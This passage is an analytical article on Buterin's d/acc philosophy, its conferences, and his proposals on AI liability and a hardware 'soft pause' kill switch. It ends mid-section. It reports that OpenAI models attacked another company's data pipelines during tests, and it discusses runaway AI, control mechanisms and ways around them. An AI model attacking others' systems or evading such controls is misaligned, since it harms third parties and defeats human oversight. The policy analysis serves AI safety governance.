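# d/acc after Zuzalu: the d/acc days and Vitalik Buterin's writing on AI safety, liability and a soft pause

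## Zuzalu, d/acc and the gatherings from Bangkok to Buenos Aires

d/acc is a philosophy of technological development that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in November 2023. The letters abbreviate "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Supporters want to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving governments or large companies more power in the process. Buterin proposed it partly as an answer to the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2024 he and others have promoted it at a series of conferences, and some of the people and tools involved go back to Zuzalu, a temporary town in Montenegro.

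### Zuzalu and Edge City

Zuzalu was a pop-up city, a community whose residents live and work together for weeks or months around shared interests. Buterin convened it in spring 2023, and about 200 people lived there for two months. People also tested software there. Zupass, an app that came out of Zuzalu, stores a person's tickets and memberships and lets them prove facts about themselves with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Residents could use it to prove that they were registered and vote in an anonymous voting system without giving their names. Hundreds of people used Zupass at Zuzalu, and thousands later used it for tickets at Devconnect, the companion event to Devcon, the Ethereum community's main conference.

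AI also came up at Zuzalu. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) reproduces a chart from Montenegro of how soon people expected advanced AI, and their estimates varied very widely.

After helping run Zuzalu, Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded Edge City, which holds month-long pop-up villages. At its village in Chiang Mai, Thailand, residents could use Cursive, an app that finds two people's shared interests by computing on their data while it stays encrypted. Buterin likes such places because many defensive tools, especially those against disease and misinformation, work on groups rather than individuals, so they need a whole group willing to try them. He thinks crypto communities, with their events and pop-ups, are good candidates.

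### What d/acc means

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), the founding essay of d/acc, was a loose reply to a manifesto in favour of technology and markets that the investor Marc Andreessen had just published. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but held that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He argued that the profit motive alone leads the world to build too much of some things and too little of others.

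Buterin chooses directions for technology by the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defence, given the technology available. In *My techno-optimism* he gives two reasons for wanting defence to be easy. The first is that fewer people get hurt. The second is that people have less need of a strong protector, and freer forms of government survive. His main example is Switzerland, which is mountainous and has weak central power. His counter-example is the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to invasion.

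He then divides defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the more neglected part, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence means clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, cheap tests and open-source vaccines. The other two kinds concern information, and differ in whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks such as wallet hacks, where they can agree, while information defence deals with cases such as disputed claims on social media, where they often cannot. His favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

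The idea of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones is older than d/acc. Buterin credits the effective altruist literature, which calls it differential technology development, and puts more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He also concedes that the sorting is imprecise. Nuclear weapons, for example, favour attack, while nuclear power favours neither side. Buterin sees such cases as a reason to refine the principle, but a critic could reply that a rule is most needed in the hard cases, above all AI.

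The name is a play on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares some of its impatience, for instance with slow drug approvals, but disagrees with it about AI and weapons. He writes that enthusiasm for military technology requires believing that the leading power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. He nonetheless describes d/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc. He has since debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc figure who writes as "Beff Jezos", in an episode of the a16z crypto show that includes a segment on whether to slow AI down.

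The 2023 essay's ideas about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, are much more speculative than its advice on air filters. Buterin rejects the plan of entrusting superintelligence to one global body, partly because nobody seems to trust any such body. He ran nine small online polls, asking about three possible monopolists on each of three platforms. In every poll, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting a single group control it, though the people who answer his polls are unlikely to represent the public. He also doubts that many rival AIs would balance one another. Ethereum had tried to stop any one program from dominating its network, and the share of the largest, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45% only through deliberate effort. He fears that the strongest superintelligent AI might pull ahead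 of the others too fast for anyone to restore the balance.

Events about defence include neurotechnology because Buterin would prefer people to merge with AI gradually. Developers would first build AI tools that ask for human input at every stage, then brain-computer interfaces that shorten the loop between thought and computation from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps eventually ways to run human minds on computers.

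By January 2025 Buterin had clarified the definition of d/acc by describing what happens when one part is missing. Without defence, he wrote, decentralized acceleration is e/acc with more participants, and everyone is exposed to whoever attacks first. Defence without decentralization means trusting a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. In his view, pursuing defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats. He complained in particular that some enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" paid too little attention to defence, which is directly relevant to the d/acc events because decentralized AI was one of their themes.

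### The Bangkok day

Buterin calls d/acc Discovery Day, held at Devcon in Bangkok on 14 November 2024, the first significant d/acc event. It was a community-led session with its own room, open to anyone with a Devcon ticket. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) announced it six weeks ahead and named Buterin and Vincent Weisser among the event's leaders. Weisser is a founder of Prime Intellect, which works on training AI across scattered computers. Devcon's event page, *d/acc Discovery Day*, adds two organisers by first name only, Tim and Juan. It lists the aims as examining the technologies, getting experts from different fields to share ideas, and inspiring "actionable outcomes and potential projects".

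The final schedule from Devcon has 36 slots totaling 445 minutes, excluding breaks. Most are talks of seven to fifteen minutes. The slots divide by subject as follows.

| Subject | Slots | Minutes | Minutes with AI in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening talks | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Neurotechnology and longevity | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Proof of personhood, identity and money | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Public epistemics | 4 | 45 | 5 |
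| Biodefence and health | 9 | 125 | 0 |
| Secure hardware and cryptography | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| Scam reporting and Swiss governance | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Decentralized AI | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Resilience | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Closing panel | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **445** | **33** |

Biodefence took up more than a quarter of the day. Alina Chan spoke on why scientists alone should not handle laboratory outbreaks, Raina MacIntyre on man-made pandemics as an existential threat, and others on clean air, open-source vaccines and cheap medical devices. The personhood block covered how to prove online that an account belongs to one real human. The options included Worldcoin's biometric checks, passports combined with zero-knowledge proofs, and Zupass.

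"Public epistemics" means how a society works out what is true. Jay Baxter presented Community Notes, and the economist Robin Hanson argued for betting markets, whose prices serve as forecasts because people lose money when they are wrong. Hanson (2024), in *Public epistemics and futarchy*, traces the idea over 35 years, from markets that estimate disputed facts to markets that help choose policies, and points to substantial trials on blockchains in the year before the talk. The late-afternoon sessions covered secure chips, a privacy-minded phone, crypto donations and payments in wartime Ukraine, and surviving global catastrophes. Munro and Wang (2024), in *d/acc social tech from a swiss perspective*, proposed a permanent "sandbox" community as a successor to the pop-up format, which would test Swiss-style decentralized government for use elsewhere. The organisers added that talk and one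 on whole brain emulation to the schedule only the day before.

Four talks had AI in their titles, totalling 33 minutes, or about 7% of the programme. Only one, an eight-minute talk by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, had a title about AI safety. According to the abstract of *NeuroAI for AI safety* (Mineault, 2024), powerful AI that does not share human aims is a risk to people, and AI modelled on the brain could both improve the understanding of brains and make AI more secure. Mineault tied this to d/acc by arguing that such research enables other technologies that favour defence.

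Eight minutes left little time to make the case, but a full version appeared within two weeks in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, 2024), a 152-page paper by a large team. It assesses several routes from neuroscience to safer AI, including training AI systems further on recordings of brain activity, using neuroscience methods to interpret the inner workings of AI models, and scaling up designs inspired by human cognition. The Amaranth Foundation, a charity that funds longevity and neuroscience research, released the paper, which the team organised around an AI safety framework that DeepMind published in 2018 (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The paper was the most developed AI safety work connected to the Bangkok day, but as a research agenda it offers little to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

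A count by title misses the talk by the economist Eli Dourado. The abstract of *The political economy of d/acc* (Dourado, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing AI risks "while preserving freedom from centralized control". Protection from such risks is a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. Dourado argues that economic history has many cases of private people supplying public goods anyway, and that the tools they used might work for AI, though the abstract doesn't name any. Including Dourado's twenty-minute slot raises the AI share to 53 minutes, or 12% of the day. Someone who accepts Buterin's view that brain-computer interfaces are part of the answer to superintelligence could also count the other neurotechnology talks, except the one on longevity, which would bring the total to 88 minutes, or a fifth of the day.

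The two talks under decentralized AI are harder to judge. Devcon's page for Weisser's talk, *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai*, has only the day's general description and a short biography. In a separate interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, Weisser and co-founder Johannes Hagemann describe a vision of widely accessible computing power and intelligence. This addresses the concentration of power, one half of d/acc. Whether it also helps defence depends on what people do with the models, since wide access helps attackers too.

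Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI was scheduled to speak for ten minutes before Weisser, but may not have spoken. The archived recording of his session, *Open + Decentralized AI* (Mostaque, 2024), lasts 25 seconds, while the recordings of Mineault, Hanson and Dourado are all within about two minutes of their allotted time. But Devcon's *Schedule changes* (2024) lists two sessions that the organisers cancelled that day, and Mostaque's is not one of them. Either a last-minute absence or a faulty recording could explain this. If he did not speak, the talks with AI in the title total only 23 minutes.

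Buterin, Hanson and Dourado ended the day with a 31-minute panel. The archive entry for *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) repeats the day's general description and doesn't summarize the discussion, so it doesn't show how much of the panel was about AI.

Three of the people Buterin had thanked for comments on the 2023 essay spoke in Bangkok: Weisser, Dourado and Juan Benet, the founder of the technology company Protocol Labs. Two others, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety research, were not on the programme. Both are among the people most worried about losing control of AI. The day had a speaker on AI safety and an economist interested in AI risk, but no session had a title or abstract about slowing AI down, regulating it or testing dangerous models.

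Buterin was very pleased with the result. Seven weeks later, he wrote that people from very different fields had come together and taken a real interest in each other's work. He contrasted this with the operas he sat through at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. He wrote that success at building such a coalition "alone shows the value of the idea".

That is the impression of an organiser who had four slots on the programme himself. He gives no attendance figures or survey results, and names no project that began at the event, although starting projects was one of the day's stated aims. The impression may well be right, since few conferences put vaccine developers, cryptographers and brain researchers on the same stage for a day. But lively interest across fields is much stronger evidence that d/acc works as a meeting point than that the technologies will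 shift the balance towards defence. Buterin's list of the fields represented (biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology) also leaves out AI.

### From Berkeley to Buenos Aires

AI became the main topic at the next event, held on 13 March 2025 at the University of California, Berkeley, in partnership with the university's centre for responsible, decentralized intelligence, Berkeley RDI. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025), an account of the day, describes a panel of Buterin, Benet and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song on how to build responsible AI in a decentralized world. A general counsel from the Decentralized AI Society moderated. Two of the three panellists had also been on the Bangkok programme. Their question was narrower than AI safety as a whole, because it presupposes that decentralized AI is worth building.

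In 2025, d/acc also featured at ETHTaipei, an Ethereum conference in Taiwan, and was the theme of a full week, from 2 to 6 June, at Edge Esmeralda, Edge City's village in California. The week brought d/acc back to the kind of temporary community where Buterin hoped people would try out the tools.

Singapore followed on 30 September 2025, at the ArtScience Museum. The programme of d/acc Day (2025) has 22 talks after the welcome, nearly all of them ten minutes long, for a total of 235 minutes. Some of the cast had been in Bangkok: Tom Cirrito, now with a portable detector for airborne germs, and Markus Haas, again with the phone system ethOS. AI was much more visible than it had been ten months earlier. Five talks dealt with it in some form, about a fifth of the time:

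- open-source AI safety, by Gabriel Chua of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency
- the further training of open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), by Chen Guang of Nous Research
- Sealion, a project of the national programme AI Singapore
- an identity system for coordination between people and AI
- a tool against deepfakes

The last of these is the clearest case of d/acc applied to AI, because it defends against one particular misuse without controlling who builds the models. Chua's talk, the only one with "safety" in its title, took ten of the day's 235 minutes, or about 4%, compared with a little under 2% for Mineault's in Bangkok. The rise in AI content therefore came mostly from people building and using AI. Most of the d/acc programme in Buenos Aires, on 19 November 2025, covered open hardware, cryptography and health.

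## The January 2025 essay on AI regulation and liability

In *d/acc: one year later*, published seven weeks after Bangkok, Buterin addressed the criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling, which came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could concentrate on building defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI might be only three years off, and superintelligence another three after that. Defences alone would then come too late, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, with regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

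Buterin admitted that his 2023 essay had no specific plan for slowing anything down, only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So he now asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be about five years away. His first answer was legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused or failed to prevent. If liability is too weak, he would support a soft pause on computing power.

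The objection has become more pressing since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that, by some estimates, AI could be training its own more powerful successors as soon as summer 2027. Some people in AI safety have given up on policy, but Hashim and colleagues consider this premature.

### Two cautions about regulation

Buterin's doubts about regulation start with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to safety-test them before release, and made developers liable if they took too little care. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model with further training). Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds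 were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them.

His own complaint was that the thresholds suited only the AI of the time. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its day, reportedly cost $6 million to train, about a seventeenth of the bill's limit. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the real gap was smaller. His second example was that, with newer models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were moving from training to inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A law that counts only training costs doesn't account for this shift.

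Buterin's other caution is about militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. The past half-century of biosecurity, he argues, shows that they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. Yet governments by default exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules.

A liability rule, which makes people pay for the damage they cause, needs no cost threshold, so it doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But Buterin concedes that liability does nothing about militaries and other actors who are in practice above the law.

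### Who should pay

Of the four groups Buterin considers holding liable, he is most drawn to users, because they decide exactly how a model is used, which its developer often can't foresee. He also expects user liability to change what companies build. An autonomous agent, which pursues a goal for a long time without further instructions, might do something catastrophic that its user never wanted. A tool that keeps responding to its user's intentions would not. If users are liable for whatever their AI does, they will probably prefer such tools, which Buterin calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and developers will probably build more of them.

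Buterin also thinks user liability has fewer side effects. A company that fears lawsuits over its customers' behaviour may keep its models secret, demand identity documents, monitor users or block whole regions. It has less reason to do so if the customers are liable.

An obvious weakness of holding users liable is that a user may be anonymous or have little money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is rich enough to be worth suing, so developers would still want to offer products that don't get their customers sued. This is a good argument for ordinary products but a weaker one for catastrophes, which may come from one careless or malicious user who is nothing like the average customer. Buterin accepts that the problem is real and that someone with resources must also have a reason to be careful.

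That leads him to deployers, who offer AI to users as a service, and developers, who build it. Both have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. The usual worry is open models, which anyone can run without a deployer and, with some effort, fine-tune to do things the developer had ruled out. Buterin answers that the most powerful models will probably be closed. If they turn out to be open, he writes, deployer liability will not be very useful but will not do much harm either. Even if he is right about the lack of harm, the rule would not make open models safer.

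He justifies both kinds of liability as a "tax" on control. People may build things that they control or things that they don't, but those who keep control must use some of it, say 20%, for society's purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it and cut off a dangerous customer, so the law can require it to do so. The company has less of a duty if it publishes the model, because it then gives up that power. The 20% is a figure of speech, and Buterin doesn't say how a court would measure it.

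The "tax" suits d/acc's goal of spreading power but fits less well with its goal of favouring defence, because a developer could escape the tax by releasing a dangerous model to everyone. The tax also applies least to an AI that nobody controls, which is the case Buterin fears most.

Buterin's most original suggestion is to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, while causing a catastrophe. Everyone with a computer network or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. Although he doesn't spell this out, they would have that reason even if the AI's maker were unknown, abroad or a military, because the owner of hijacked equipment is usually easy to find.

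It is also the hardest of the four to defend as fair, since the owner is a victim of the attack. Buterin says these owners are more certain to have money, but many hospitals, universities and small laboratories don't have much. He doesn't reply directly to either point in the essay. The closest he comes is a general warning against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits.

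### An invented example

Suppose a freelancer sets an AI agent to work, and the agent hacks a poorly secured laboratory and causes $10 billion of damage. The freelancer has $1 million, the service that offers the agent has $2 billion, the developer has $500 billion and the laboratory's owner has $200 million. These figures are invented. Suppose too that only one of them is liable, and that the victims don't have to prove carelessness.

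The accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the expected damage was $10 million. Any precaution that would have prevented it for less than that was worth taking. But someone who thinks only of their own finances will spend no more than their own expected loss, which is a thousandth of what they would have to pay if it happened.

| Who is liable | Pays | Damage left unpaid | Most that is worth spending on prevention |
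|---|---|---|---|
| User | $1 million | $9.999 billion | $1,000 |
| Deployer | $2 billion | $8 billion | $2 million |
| Developer | $10 billion | None | $10 million |
| Laboratory's owner | $200 million | $9.8 billion | $200,000 |

If only the user is liable, the victims get one cent for every $100 of damage. Safety suffers too, because the freelancer has no financial reason to buy a $100,000 precaution, even if it is worth $10 million to everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company could create the same problem by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns only $1 million.

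Buterin's reply about average customers works if the user is a large bank, which could pay in full and would probably insist on a safer agent before using one. For the freelancer, the remedy is to make a richer party liable as well, which is roughly what Buterin concludes. The example also shows why the equipment rule appeals to him. The laboratory could pay only 2% of the damage, but it would have reason to spend up to $200,000 on its security, and so would thousands of others like it. Better security would also help against human hackers.

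### Proof, insurance and harms too large for a court

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who works on AI catastrophes, identifies two main gaps in American law. Victims must prove that the company was negligent, and courts face tight limits on punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the harm done.

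Weil would close the first gap with strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and can put others in great danger even when done carefully. The comparison fits developers better than users, because few companies train frontier models but using AI is no longer uncommon.

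Strict liability still leaves the question of who caused the harm. A model's behaviour depends partly on its developer and partly on whoever deploys it, and there are few precedents for dividing the blame, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Buterin's preference for placing liability on users would make this simpler, because victims would only need to find out whose agent it was. It is doubtful that it would also steer people towards tools, because Eastland finds that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are expanding their use of agents while the question of who pays is still open.

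An incident in July 2026 raised the question of who would be liable. OpenAI confirmed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so three of Buterin's four rules would place liability on it. The fourth would have placed liability on Hugging Face if the models had gone on to cause a catastrophe with its equipment.

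Compulsory insurance could help when the liable party is poor. Weil's framework, as described in Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk, combines strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the invented example, a fair price for covering the freelancer would be $10 million, ten times everything the freelancer owns. If the developer made the agent safer and cut the chance of disaster to one in a million, the price would drop to $10,000. That would reward safe design if insurers could judge the risk, which is difficult with so few past cases. Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a large say in who may use powerful AI, and someone who shares Buterin's dislike of gatekeepers might object.

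Liability does not work if a disaster is so large that nobody can collect damages. A company has no financial reason to fear a lawsuit if nobody will be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages after smaller accidents.

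In another hypothetical case, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $100 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same danger. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the developer's expected liability equal that loss, a court would have to charge $100 billion for the small accident, because it has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening. Very few companies could pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which experts disagree about enormously.

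In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The danger would then remain, but without the accidents that warn of it. Weil therefore wants the size of the damages to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small accident is correlated with the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but courts would have to make a technical judgment that AI researchers would find hard.

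Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can achieve. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability deals directly with the core problem. Weil's case is strong for large but survivable accidents like the one at the laboratory, but for a catastrophe that ends the courts, it depends on punitive damages that American law mostly doesn't allow.

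Buterin expects less from liability than Weil does. He calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Both are meant to allow time for better defences, and he likes liability partly because it also gives people an incentive to adopt them. He cites Taiwan, which has been experimenting with liability for false advertising, a form of information defence.

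### The law in late 2026

Since Buterin wrote, the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set common EU rules for AI liability claims. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt. The interview also covers the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back.

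In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen it:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them, as the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley explains in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
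- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

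The draft SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 2 December 2026, goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The developer in the invented example would therefore probably pay. Buterin would rather start with users, but the draft does place liability on a party that can afford the damage.

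Besides its liability provisions, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. When the sponsors announced their outline in November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties punish a company for breaking the rules but, unlike liability, do not compensate the people it has harmed.

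Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would start in about June 2028, more than three years into the five-year period Buterin was planning for.

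## The proposed soft pause on AI computing power

Buterin writes that if he were convinced the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, he would choose a soft pause, which is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Governments would build this ability in advance and use it only if the danger became acute. He thinks the extra time could be very valuable because a year of "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

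### How the weekly signatures would work

Others had already proposed that owners register their AI hardware and that someone verify where it is. Governments would then know which machines to order off. Buterin's more advanced version makes the machines stop by themselves:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip, a component designed to resist interference, into industrial AI hardware. They leave consumer hardware alone.
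2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. If the trusted chip receives all three signatures, the machine runs for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the machine stops.

The signatures are the same for every device, so a set that lets one machine run works for all of them. The three bodies therefore can't spare a favoured company or shut down only a hostile country. They might still try to secretly give the signatures to an ally while publicly refusing to sign. To prevent that, the trusted chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could copy them.

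Suppose one of the three bodies sees alarming behaviour in a new AI system and refuses to sign. Even if the other two sign as usual, every equipped data centre in the world stops within a week, when the last full set of signatures expires. A hospital or an army can't get an exemption, because no signature can restart only its own machines. The data centres all restart when all three bodies sign again.

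The pause cuts an equipped machine's computing power by 100%, so the overall reduction of 90 to 99% depends on how much of the world's hardware carries the device. The remaining computing power would come from consumer equipment, older chips and hidden hardware. The pause lasts until the last objecting body withdraws its objection, and nothing in the mechanism limits it to one or two years.

### Buterin's case for it

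Buterin argues that merely having the switch would do developers little harm, and that it would be useful if near-superintelligent AI started doing things that risked catastrophe. Limiting it to industrial hardware avoids putting spy chips in laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. The weekly check-in would also help keep the scheme from being extended to ordinary owners, who would find it annoying enough to resist.

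Buterin also expects the scheme to stay useful longer than rules based on training costs. Through several generations of AI, quality has depended heavily on computing power, and he thinks cutting that power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. A legal order to shut down tends to come with exceptions, especially for militaries, while a device in the hardware makes exceptions difficult. Inspectors could check the hardware at random.

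The last argument is only partly convincing. The device makes it hard to exempt a user after the machines are installed, but a government could still exempt its army by ordering chips made without the device.

### What a cut would undo

Dividing the logarithm of the cut by the logarithm of yearly growth gives the number of years of growth that the cut reverses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, or doubled every ten months. For all major chip designers, it estimates a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

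| Yearly growth of the stock | Growth undone by a 10-fold cut | Growth undone by a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.3 times | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

A 90% cut would thus return the world to the computing power it had two or three years earlier, and a 99% cut to what it had four to six years earlier. Researchers would keep what they had learned since then, so AI would not go back that far.

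The two ends of Buterin's range, cuts of 90% and 99%, would leave very different amounts of computing power. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. Even a 90% cut would have left 2 million, slightly more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI was using at the time and enough, if gathered in one place, to keep a leading AI company running. A 99% cut would have left 200,000, about half of what OpenAI had a year earlier.

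### How long the switch would take to build

Chips already in use do not have the device. If they all stay in service and every new chip has it, the old chips will make up a tenth of the stock once the stock has grown tenfold. If the stock doubles every ten months, this takes about 33 months, the 2.8 years in the table. At the faster rates, it takes 23 to 25 months. It takes twice as long for 99% of the stock to have the device.

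If every new industrial chip had the device from January 2027, the switch would cover 90% of the stock between December 2028 and October 2029. The later date is just inside the five years Buterin was planning for in January 2025. The switch would not cover 99% until late 2030 at the earliest. Some of the estimates in the previous section have AI training its own more powerful successors as soon as summer 2027. If the stock triples each year, only about 42% of it would have the device by July 2027, so more than half the world's computing power would keep running during a pause.

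These dates could be too late or too early. Owners will retire some old chips, which will speed up coverage. Slower growth would delay it, and growth may already be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 in 2023. Manufacturers would also have to design the device, and governments would have to agree on it, before coverage could begin.

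### Aschenbrenner's alternative

Governments already regulate AI hardware through export controls, an approach Buterin describes as trusting one's own side but not the other. He discusses a more ambitious version from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Buterin's account, the United States would race ahead until it had a decisive lead, then use it to make China accept a cap on its AI hardware.

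Buterin thinks this is risky and could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization. If the world has to limit people, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of organizing cooperation.

The distribution of chips makes his alternative look somewhat more acceptable to the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If both lost 90%, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China, and China might refuse for that reason.

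The scheme would have to include China. By the same figures, if it covered every chip outside China and none inside, pressing the switch would cut the world's computing power by about 90%, which meets the lower end of Buterin's target. But China would then have nearly all the computing power that was left, and no American government would press the switch if that were the result.

Coinlive reports that a critic on X called the proposal naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought clearly wouldn't happen. Buterin agreed that it was daunting but replied that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult to some extent. That is fair, but he didn't say in his reply who would deal with a country that refused.

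### Tampering, hidden chips and a single veto

A trusted chip has to resist tampering by the machine's owner, who may have it for years and may have a government's resources. Random inspections would discourage tampering, but only in countries that let the inspectors in. The d/acc day in Bangkok included talks on secure chips, and the soft pause would depend heavily on that kind of work.

Secret production is a harder problem, because protecting the device from tampering doesn't stop anyone from making chips without it. Concentrated ownership helps. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could cover most of it by visiting five companies. But a 90% cut would also have to include hundreds of smaller owners, some of whom would have reasons to hide.

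Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can start a pause and the other two cannot prevent it. As an invented example, suppose each body independently has a 2% chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel or a stolen key. The chance of an unwanted shutdown is then about 5.9% a year, compared with about 0.1% if two signatures were enough. But if a real emergency came and each body had an even chance of recognising it, requiring all three signatures would cause a shutdown 87.5% of the time, and requiring two would do so only 50% of the time. Buterin's version is the right one for somebody who fears a runaway AI much more than a needless shutdown.

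It also makes each signatory worth capturing, because a government that controlled one could threaten to halt AI everywhere. Carrying out the threat would halt that government's own machines too, which is a real deterrent. But a government with a secret stock of chips without the device would not be deterred, and would gain more than anyone from a pause.

### Better algorithms and other users

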